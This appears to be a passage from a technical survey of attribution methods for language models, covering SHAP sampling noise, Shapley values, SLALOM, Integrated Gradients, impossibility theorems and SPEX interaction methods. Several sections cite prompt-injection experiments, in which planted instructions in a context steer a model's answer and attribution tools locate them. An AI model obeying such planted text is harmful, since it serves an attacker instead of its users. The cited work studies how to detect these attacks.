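Random masks also make the scores noisy. The simplest estimate of a word's effect compares the average result of the runs that kept it with the average of the runs that removed it, but the other 299 words also change from run to run. If every word adds the same small amount a, the total varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of about 8.7a. After 100 runs, the standard error of one word's score is about 1.7a, which is larger than the word's effect. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and reducing it to 0.2a takes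 about 7,500. A linear fit can subtract the other words' separate effects once there are more runs than words, but their joint effects remain as noise.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this noise in two BERT classifiers. They explained the same texts with five random seeds, which changed only the masks. The table shows KernelSHAP's results for 500 Yelp reviews.

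| Masks per review | Rank correlation between seeds | Words shared among the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |

With 200 masks, two explanations of the same review shared only about one of their five most important words. Averaging over 25 random orders was more stable, with a correlation of 0.84, but took 184 seconds per review. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues think this happens because a long text contains many short phrases that can change the classification, and a small sample misses some of them.

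These figures come from small classifiers, so they don't show how many runs a current language model needs. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 thesis chapter, still relies on the same measurements. The noise in a larger model will depend on how many parts of the prompt matter and how strongly they interact.

Averaging over many prompts can reduce the noise. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how adjectives affect five language models. It sampled only 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks per question, but covered 285 questions, which took 57,000 runs per model. The ten strongest adjectives had statistically significant effects in every model. This supports a claim about an adjective's effect in general, but doesn't make the explanation of any single answer reliable, because each explanation still rests on 200 masks.

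Another approach is to train a separate network to predict the scores. Yang and colleagues' network was about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 masks and always gave the same scores for the same text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on a language model's prompts and responses. The network then estimates which sentences of a new prompt influenced the response without running the language model again. Such networks remove the variation between seeds, but their scores can still be wrong.

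The same caution applies to *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit for an answer among web sources. It has a language model judge how well each source supports each key point of the original answer, then calculates Shapley values from those judgments. The resulting scores are more stable than those obtained by regenerating the answer for every subset of sources and having a language model grade each version, because those grades are noisy. However, *MaxShapley*'s scores measure how well a source supports the answer, not how much it influenced the model.

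### Two passages with the same answer

More runs don't help when the parts of a prompt duplicate each other. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in its context gives the date as April 22, 2025, and another is a planted instruction to output that date. For simplicity, suppose the model gives this answer with probability 1 if it sees at least one of these passages and 0 if it sees neither.

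Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of 1 − 1 = 0, because when either is removed, the other keeps the probability at 1. An investigator relying on these scores would conclude that the planted instruction had no effect. The Shapley value averages each passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages could be added. The first passage added raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each passage comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½.

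The Shapley values are more informative here, but they don't show how the passages work together. Wang and colleagues also describe a model that has to work out whether Alice is taller than Charlie. One passage says Alice is taller than Bob, and another says Bob is taller than Charlie. If the model needs both to answer, each again gets a Shapley value of ½. The scores are the same whether either passage alone is enough or both are necessary. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, because it gives each passage a score of 0 when either is enough and 1 when both are necessary.

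A linear surrogate can't represent the *Andor* case either. When fitted to all four masks with equal weight, it gives each passage a coefficient of ½ and adds a constant of ¼. It therefore predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Because the fit includes every possible mask, these errors come entirely from the surrogate's additive form.

When a model answers from search results, the retrieved documents tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. If ten passages each contain the answer, the Shapley value of each is 0.1. With masks that keep each passage half the time, removing a passage changes the result by only 1/512 on average, or about 0.002, because it has an effect only when the other nine are absent. A sample of 32 such masks has only a 3% chance of including one that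 removes all ten, and without that mask every passage appears irrelevant.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to have trouble when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding out some masks and checking whether the surrogate predicts their results. If its predictions stay poor as the number of runs grows, interactions are a more likely cause than sampling noise. But this check can miss the case of ten duplicates. The held-out masks will probably all keep at least one of the passages, so a surrogate that ignores all ten will predict their results correctly.

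Wang and colleagues try to recover such passages by averaging only the largest fifth or so of each passage's measured effects. This raises the score of a passage that matters in only a few combinations. The result is no longer a Shapley value, though, and the scores need not add up to the total effect.

Sometimes the model's own response duplicates information from a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores sources for the sentence about his age, the sentence about his birth stays in place. Removing the source of his birth year may then have little effect, even though his age depends on that year. A source can also get a low score because the model already has the fact in its weights.

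### Prompts unlike anything in training

Random masks are especially likely to produce the unfamiliar prompts that Bastings and Filippova warn about. Removing about half the words from "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" might leave "The tongue Angela is". If the probability of "German" falls, the cause may be the missing surname or the broken English. Every score calculated from v(S) combines these two effects. Using more masks measures the combined effect more precisely but doesn't separate the two. Masks set aside for checking don't reveal the problem, because they produce equally broken text.

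Removing whole sentences preserves the grammar but can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John, so the edit adds a false claim as well as removing a true one. Leave-one-out disturbs a long prompt less than masking half of it does, but it misses duplicates.

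Researchers can replace a word instead of deleting it. Yang and colleagues use a padding token, which normally fills empty space in an input. Rauba and colleagues swap each token for others with similar vectors, which is more likely to keep the text natural. But if the closest match to "Merkel" is another German politician, the model will still answer "German", and "Merkel" will get a low score. What the score measures depends on the replacement, just as it depends on the choice of a reference prompt. Here it measures whether the model distinguishes between the two names, not whether its answer depends on having a name there at all.

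Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They compare the probability of the response given the actual prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

A(i) = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token that could fill the gap, with each token weighted by the probability the language model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. Implausible replacements therefore have little influence.

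The scores now depend on how predictable the word is. Suppose "Merkel" is one token, and the model gives "German" a probability of 0.9 with that surname and 0.1 with any other. If the model gives "Merkel" a probability of 0.8 in that position, the average probability of "German" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the score is log(0.9 / 0.74), or about 0.20. If the probability of "Merkel" is only 0.1, the average falls to 0.18 and the score rises to 1.61. The answer depends on the surname equally in both cases, but a predictable surname adds less to what the rest of the prompt already suggests.

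### When a few runs are enough

Grouping words into larger parts reduces several of these problems. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, divide programming prompts into meaningful units, such as the task description or a single requirement. In their example, a 200-token prompt becomes eight units, which cuts the possible subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. In their code-generation tests, the method used about seven altered prompts per explanation, compared with about 142 for a method that scores tokens. With GPT-4.1-nano, the average cost fell from about $0.015 to $0.002.

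Seven runs still cover few of the possible subsets, so these scores are rough estimates of Shapley values. Vitale and colleagues tested them by inserting a nonsense sentence into each prompt and checking how much credit it received. For one model, the nonsense got an average of 1.1% of the credit, compared with 4.4% under token-level scoring. The test is fairly easy, however, because they kept only prompts for which the nonsense left the output unchanged, and a unit's score depends partly on how the output changes when that unit is removed from the full prompt. They also acknowledge that removing whole units can produce unusual inputs.

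ContextCite also works better with larger parts. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the effects of masks less accurately. They suggest this may be because an answer depends on many individual words, or because words interact more strongly than sentences do.

For very long contexts, Wang and colleagues start with large groups and narrow them down. To find the five most important of 200 passages, their method scores ten groups of 20, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until every group is a single passage, never scoring more than ten groups at once. In one test, it found 89% of the malicious passages that an attacker had planted. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in a similar way. It can also run the tests on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the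 less faithful its scores are to the original model.

A small number of runs gives the most reliable results when one part of the prompt has a large effect of its own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in contexts for Llama-3-8B, and 91 of 100 attacks succeeded. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in 90 of those 91 cases. A sparse linear surrogate suits such attacks because a single source controls the response.

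A question about one passage may need no sampling. A researcher can test whether the passage makes a particular answer more likely, given everything else in the prompt, by running the model once with the passage and once without it. If the model's probabilities are readable, the difference is exact for that deletion. Two suspect passages require four runs. In the *Andor* example, those runs would give a probability of 1 with both passages, 1 with each one alone and 0 with neither. These results would show that the planted instruction was enough to produce the answer but wasn't necessary, which can't be determined from either the leave-one-out scores or the Shapley values alone.

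## Mathematical limits of giving each word one score

Running a model on more altered prompts reduces the sampling noise in word scores, but it doesn't remove the errors that come from giving each word only one score. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved one limit of such scores from the arithmetic of attention.

### Sums and averages

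An additive model gives each token a weight and adds up the weights:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

An additive model computes its output as F = b + Σᵢ wᵢ(tᵢ), where b is a constant and wᵢ(tᵢ) is the weight of token tᵢ at position i. In a program that sorts reviews, F is the log-odds of a positive verdict. Leemann and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can't match an additive model on every text up to a maximum length of two or more tokens, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

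The proof uses a text of one word repeated k times, such as "perfect perfect perfect". All the copies have the same key and value vectors, so softmax gives each an attention weight of 1/k. If v is the value vector of one copy, the head outputs k · (1/k) · v = v. The hidden state at the position used for classification is also the same for every k, so the rest of the network gives the same output. In an additive model, the k-th copy changes the output by its own weight, so the model can match the network only if that weight is zero.

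Extra heads don't help, because each one computes the same kind of average. Extra layers don't help either, because all positions leave the first layer with identical hidden states, and the same argument then applies to each later layer.

However, the proof assumes that the model has no information about token positions and no special token at the start. If an attention head gives a start token and each copy of "perfect" the same raw score, the copies together receive 1/2 of the attention weight when there is one copy, 2/3 when there are two and 3/4 when there are three. The output can therefore depend on the number of copies, k. Current language models encode positions and usually use a start token, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

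Leemann and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because the MLP layer would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. This argument is weaker than the proof. A sum is an average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the layer would only need to approximate a product of two numbers rather than memorise every text.

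Their experiments are better evidence, since they used ordinary models with position information. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and trained transformers on labels drawn from the sums. When they then repeated "perfect" more and more times, the transformers' output hardly changed, whatever the number of layers. A simple fully connected network followed the sum fairly well. A four-layer BERT model gave these log-odds:

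| Text | BERT's output |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To fit the first two rows, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", far from the actual 0.0.

Texts made of one repeated word almost never occurred in training, where the average text had 15 words. On ordinary mixtures of the ten words, the mismatch was smaller. A linear surrogate fitted to a 12-layer GPT-2 model had a mean squared error of 0.26, or a typical error of about 0.5, while the log-odds behind the labels had a standard deviation of about 2.4.

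The theorem also concerns a single additive formula for all texts, while an explanation only has to fit altered versions of one prompt. "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" contains no repeated word, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it. Shapley values are defined for any function, so the theorem doesn't make them meaningless, but it undermines the habit of reading them as the amount each word adds. If a model outputs 2.5 for one or more copies of "perfect" and 0 for an empty text, each of five copies gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing any four leaves the output at 2.5.

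### A surrogate with two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that averages instead of adding. They call it the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value v, which is the output the token would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines its influence when other tokens are present:

F(t) = α₁ · v(t₁) + α₂ · v(t₂) + … + αₙ · v(tₙ)

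αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / [exp(s(t₁)) + … + exp(s(tₙ))]

With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importances, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0. If exp(s) were three times as large for "worst", the prediction would fall to about −1.3. The two scores also separate two kinds of unimportant word. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could override it.

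If a model follows the SLALOM formula exactly, 2m − 1 runs are enough to recover both scores for each of m different tokens. Running each token alone gives its value, and running m − 1 two-token texts gives the relative importances. This procedure is numerically unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to 5,000 altered texts instead.

Leemann and colleagues then removed up to ten words from reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The most accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the best competing method. It took 3.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 11.6 for SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. But SLALOM and SHAP tied when tested only on how well they ranked words, so SLALOM's more accurate predictions matter less to someone who only wants to find the most influential words.

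SLALOM still can't represent many combinations of words. Its output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest token values. If "not" and "bad" both have negative values, no choice of importances makes "not bad" positive. Most of the tests involved small classifiers, so they give little evidence of how well the formula fits a large model's next-word predictions.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

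Integrated Gradients doesn't fit a surrogate. It follows a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradient along the way. The score of input number j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. In a language model, each xⱼ is one number in a token's vector, and the token's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. The baseline serves as a reference prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a baseline in which every token's vector is zero, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

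People often cite two properties in favour of Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the method uses many baselines, as SHAP often does, the average output over them replaces f(x′). Linearity means that when f is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

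Integrated Gradients is complete only if the function f is smooth enough along the path. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 halfway and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is 0 wherever it exists, so the score is 0 even though the output rises by 1.

Nguyen found a practical version of this problem in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The selection of experts can change abruptly along the path. When Nguyen let the model reselect experts at each step, the scores differed greatly from the actual change in output. Keeping the experts fixed reduced this error substantially, but it also sent the baseline through experts that the model might not have selected for it.

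### The same score for opposite behaviour

Even when completeness holds exactly, the scores can hide what a user wants to know. Both functions below have a single input, and their outputs are 1 higher at the actual input of 1 than at the baseline of 0, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases.

| Input | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (actual input) | 1 | 1 |
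| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

At the actual input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, so a user who took the positive score to mean that a larger input raises the output would be right about f but wrong about g.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this to models with many inputs. Their user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the actual input, such as rising and falling. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right about any model that rises, and q the lowest chance for any model that falls. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for interpreting its scores,

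p + q ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin also gets p + q = 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary within a neighbourhood of its actual value and that at least some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in the chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks can easily represent such functions.

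The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues fixes the function's behaviour near the input and changes the function farther away until its average over the baseline reaches a chosen value. Linearity separates this input's score from the others, and completeness determines the score from the output at the input and the average over the baseline. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, and a model can have a score of zero even though its output changes with the input.

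The plain gradient avoids this problem because it gives the slope at the input and needs no baseline. For a small enough change, it can always distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one. It gives little information about larger changes, such as replacing one word with another.

The scores for a particular language model may well point in the right direction, but the theorem shows that they can't establish this without further knowledge of the model. The theorem deals with continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few values. A position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so the theorem seems to apply to questions about replacing "Merkel" with other names. But a word that is either present or masked has only two values, with none in between where the function could behave differently.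 The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP is uninformative about deleting words, although duplicates and other interactions can still make its scores misleading.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a user with a precise question can often answer it by running the model repeatedly. In the example above, one run at 1.1 shows which way the output moves. To find out whether a model depends on an input at all, a user can try random values near the actual one and check whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, the chance of missing a real dependence approaches zero as the number of runs increases.

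Testing whether a model depends on particular inputs can take many runs. By one estimate, deciding whether a model reacts to ten pixels of a watermark would take about 20,000 runs to detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined together. But some questions about prompts need far fewer runs. For example, checking whether a different name changes the answer takes only one more.

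Language models make it easy to leave the question vague, because each word they produce becomes input for the next. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", so they should get credit if the question is what made "noir" likely at that point. If the question is which English word accounts for "noir", the answer is "black", and the French words shouldn't share the credit.

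In a test with 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the words of the question received 25%. These percentages don't show that the question mattered less than the model's own text. Nguyen recommends stating which output a score explains, what stays fixed and which parts of the text can receive credit. These choices define what the score measures, but the theorem still limits what a complete and linear score can reveal about nearby inputs.

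### Rankings across equally good models

A more recent theorem asks whether explanations survive retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model. They show that no ranking can have all three of these properties when inputs are interchangeable enough for equally good models to rank them differently:

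- It is faithful if it puts input j above input k whenever the model being explained gives j a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

To prove this, suppose two training runs produce equally accurate credit models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of these two inputs above the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

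The conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that training can produce both orders. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, but whether the premise holds for a particular dataset has to be tested. In a set of breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between 50 retrained models. High correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, one pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.86, yet no pair was unstable, because the correlated inputs differed clearly in importance.

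One proposed remedy is to average SHAP scores over many retrained models and report close scores as ties. For the two tumour measurements, averaging over 25 models reduced disagreements only from about 45% to 30%. Retraining a large language model 25 times would also be far too expensive for most researchers.

This theorem has little bearing on why one given language model answered "German". A ranking can be faithful to that model even if a retrained copy would rank the words differently, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests on the breast cancer data with small neural networks, most of the instability came from changing the model. Across 20 trained networks, 87% of input pairs were unstable, compared with 11% when the researchers kept one network and changed only the random data that SHAP uses as its baseline.

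Variation between training runs matters more for general claims, such as that models trained on a certain dataset rely on names more than on the rest of a prompt. Direct evidence for language models is limited. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, five times to classify film reviews, and 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs changed order of importance in more than a tenth of comparisons. They measured importance by the attention each token received, so this test doesn't show how stable SHAP or Integrated Gradients would be. They describe the result as preliminary.

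### Worst cases and typical prompts

These theorems don't show how often word scores mislead people on typical prompts. A single counterexample disproves a guarantee, but trained models may rarely behave like the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the training data or training procedure could make scores more reliable than their theorem guarantees.

Their own experiments give the reply little support outside language. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because those models were simpler, but no method did much better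 than chance on images.

None of these networks processed text, and the questions were about small changes to numbers. An additive surrogate can work very well for deciding which passage to remove, as ContextCite did with planted instructions.

Good results on such prompts don't guarantee a reliable score on the next one, but researchers can check a short prompt directly. For the Merkel prompt, 128 runs cover every combination of words kept and removed. If a sum of separate word effects reproduces the model's output in every run, an additive explanation is adequate for deletions from that prompt. Otherwise, the error of the best-fitting sum measures how much the words' effects depend on one another.

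## Explaining combinations of words instead of single words

When adding up the effects of single words cannot match a model's outputs, researchers can add terms for pairs, triples and larger sets of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this need with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier rates it as positive, but masking "never" turns the rating negative. Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" supports a positive rating only when "never" comes before it.

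### A term for every set of words

Let f(S) be the model's output when only the parts in S remain in the prompt. The Fourier transform of f gives every set of parts T its own coefficient, F(T):

f(S) = Σ over all sets T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of parts of T that remain. The coefficient counts as +F(T) if this number is even and as −F(T) if it is odd. Each coefficient is a signed average over all 2ⁿ masks:

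F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ over all sets S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · f(S)

The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. A single word's coefficient is −½ times the average change in output from adding that word, so a word that raises the output on average has a negative coefficient. The coefficients of larger sets measure interactions among their words.

In the earlier example, a model needs two passages to work out whether Alice is taller than Charlie. Its output is 1 with both passages and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each passage and 1/4 for the pair.

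| Passages kept | Model's output | Sum of the four terms | Sum without the pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 | −1/4 |
| First only | 0 | 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second only | 0 | 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 | 3/4 |

The last column is the additive formula with the smallest squared error over the four masks. The variance of f equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the coefficient for the empty set. Here the variance is 3/16, and the coefficients for single passages contribute 2/16, so the best additive fit explains two thirds of the variance.

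In the *Andor* example, where either passage was enough, each passage also has a coefficient of −1/4, but the pair's coefficient is −1/4 instead of 1/4. The sign of the pair's coefficient distinguishes these two cases, which have identical Shapley values.

The additive share shrinks quickly as a model needs more words. If the output is 1 when all of k words remain and 0 otherwise, every coefficient has a size of 1/2ᵏ. There are 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets, and k of them are single words, so

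additive share = k / (2ᵏ − 1)

If an output appears only when all of a set of words are present, and each word is independently kept or removed with equal probability, the best additive formula explains 43% of the variance in the output for three words, 16% for five and 1% for ten. Real outputs usually combine such all-or-nothing requirements with separate word effects, so an additive formula can explain much more of the variance on an actual prompt.

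Fourier coefficients are awkward to read, because it takes 32 of them to express a single requirement that five words all be present. Another representation has one coefficient for each set of words that must all be present, so it expresses the same requirement in one term. Kang and colleagues still estimate the Fourier coefficients first. Small errors in the model's measured outputs stay small in the Fourier coefficients, but the conversion doubles them for each word in the set, so an error of 0.01 in a five-word coefficient becomes 0.32.

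### Finding the large coefficients

A prompt with 100 parts has about 75 million sets of five, and one with 1,000 parts has about 8 trillion. Older interaction methods fit a coefficient for every set up to a chosen size. In tests by Kang and colleagues, these methods could handle sets of four only for inputs of up to 15 parts, and pairs only for inputs of up to 63.

Their own method, SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer), avoids this enumeration by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that those belong to small sets. It then works in four steps:

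1. Run the model on a structured group of masks, usually 2⁸ = 256. A small Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, and each coefficient falls into exactly one of them. If only about 100 coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs after switching a fixed selection of parts, so that masked parts return and kept parts disappear. This reverses the sign of F(T) if the switch affects an odd number of T's parts. For example, switching only "never" reverses the coefficient of "never" and "fails" together but not that of "acting".
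3. Use the pattern of signs over many switches to identify the set behind each large sum.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and repeat. SPEX uses three different groupings to make this more likely.

The third step uses error-correcting codes, which add check bits to a message so that a receiver can locate bits that flipped in transmission. SPEX chooses its switches from such a code, and the signs act as check bits. A set of words is represented as a row of bits, with a 1 for each word in the set and 0s elsewhere. The decoder treats the 1s as errors in a message of all zeros and locates them. With the usual settings, it is guaranteed to succeed if the number of words plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee therefore allows two wrong signs for a three-word set and none for a five-word set.

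The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, but it is large even for short prompts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put it at about 20,000 for sets of up to five parts in a prompt of 100 parts. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues used 31,488 runs for inputs of 93 to 215 parts and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts. With a smaller setting, they used 7,872 runs for the shorter inputs.

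### Additive scores and SPEX compared

Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicts the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average output, and negative for predictions worse than that.

The inputs were 160 film reviews and 100 questions from each of two reading tests, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. The table shows some of the results.

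| Task and number of parts | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
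| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's scores did worse than a constant in 11 of the 17 groups of inputs, including every group of reviews with more than 31 words. They beat the constant on the shorter reviews and in four of the nine groups of questions. Kang and colleagues consider the decline on longer inputs unsurprising, because Shapley values only have to add up to the output on the full prompt.

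Sampling noise may contribute to SHAP's poor results, but even exact Shapley values can predict a model's outputs less accurately than a constant does. If a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding up these values predicts an output of 2/3 when two of the words remain, but the actual output is 0. Across all eight ways of masking the three words, the Shapley values give an R² of about −0.9, while the best additive fit reaches 0.43. The results therefore show that SHAP scores poorly predict outputs on heavily masked prompts, a task Shapley values are not designed for.

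LIME is a fairer comparison, and SPEX beat it in every group. Its lead was largest on short HotpotQA inputs and much smaller on some long ones. For inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX used an average of 73 coefficients but left 37% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from larger sets, many small effects or errors in the search.

### ProxySPEX and its trees

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of words has a large coefficient, some of its smaller subsets usually do too. Their method, ProxySPEX, runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the language model again.

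A decision tree checks whether one part is present, and the result determines which part it checks next. For the Alice example, a tree first checks for one passage and returns 0 if it is missing. Otherwise, it checks for the other passage and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Working backwards through the tree gives the coefficients. At each check for part i, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients goes to the sets without i, and half their difference, absent minus present, goes to the same sets with i added. The second check has branches of 0 and 1, so it gives 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for the second passage. Combining these with the 0 on the first check's other branch gives 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each passage alone and 1/4 for the pair, the same coefficients as before.

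ProxySPEX builds 500 to 5,000 trees by gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It then adds up the trees' coefficients and keeps only the largest. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the full list. An optional last step re-estimates the remaining coefficients by regression on the original runs.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four tasks:

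| Task | Examples | Parts per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama |
| Images with captions | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The number of masks was α · n · log₂(n), where n is the number of parts and α was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The smallest budget for 64 sentences was therefore 768 masks, and the largest for 512 words was 36,864. An input with 100 parts would need about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. These budgets are much larger than ContextCite's.

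ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks 15% to 25% more accurately than LASSO, the additive baseline. LASSO's accuracy levelled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. This is consistent with the remaining error coming from interactions, because an additive formula has no terms for them, however much data it is fitted to. Removing the parts selected using ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected using LASSO.

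For film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. It was only about three times as fast with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP, partly because fitting the trees takes time. In these tests, SPEX matched LASSO only when the number of masks was large.

### Evidence for sparse and hierarchical interactions

The direct evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 samples across the film reviews and image captions. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9 and listed the largest coefficients. For each listed set, they removed one part at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also listed. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were listed.

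This measure makes the hierarchy look somewhat stronger than it is. Removing the only word from a single-word set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output, which is usually large, so single words score close to 100% almost automatically. A stricter measure, which counts a set only if all of its subsets are listed, fell somewhat as the list grew, though Butler and colleagues still saw it as strong support for hierarchy.

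Some hierarchy also comes from the Fourier representation itself. If a model's output changes only when five words are all present, all 32 subsets of those words have equally large coefficients. This helps ProxySPEX find the combination, but a large coefficient for a pair doesn't prove that the pair has an effect of its own.

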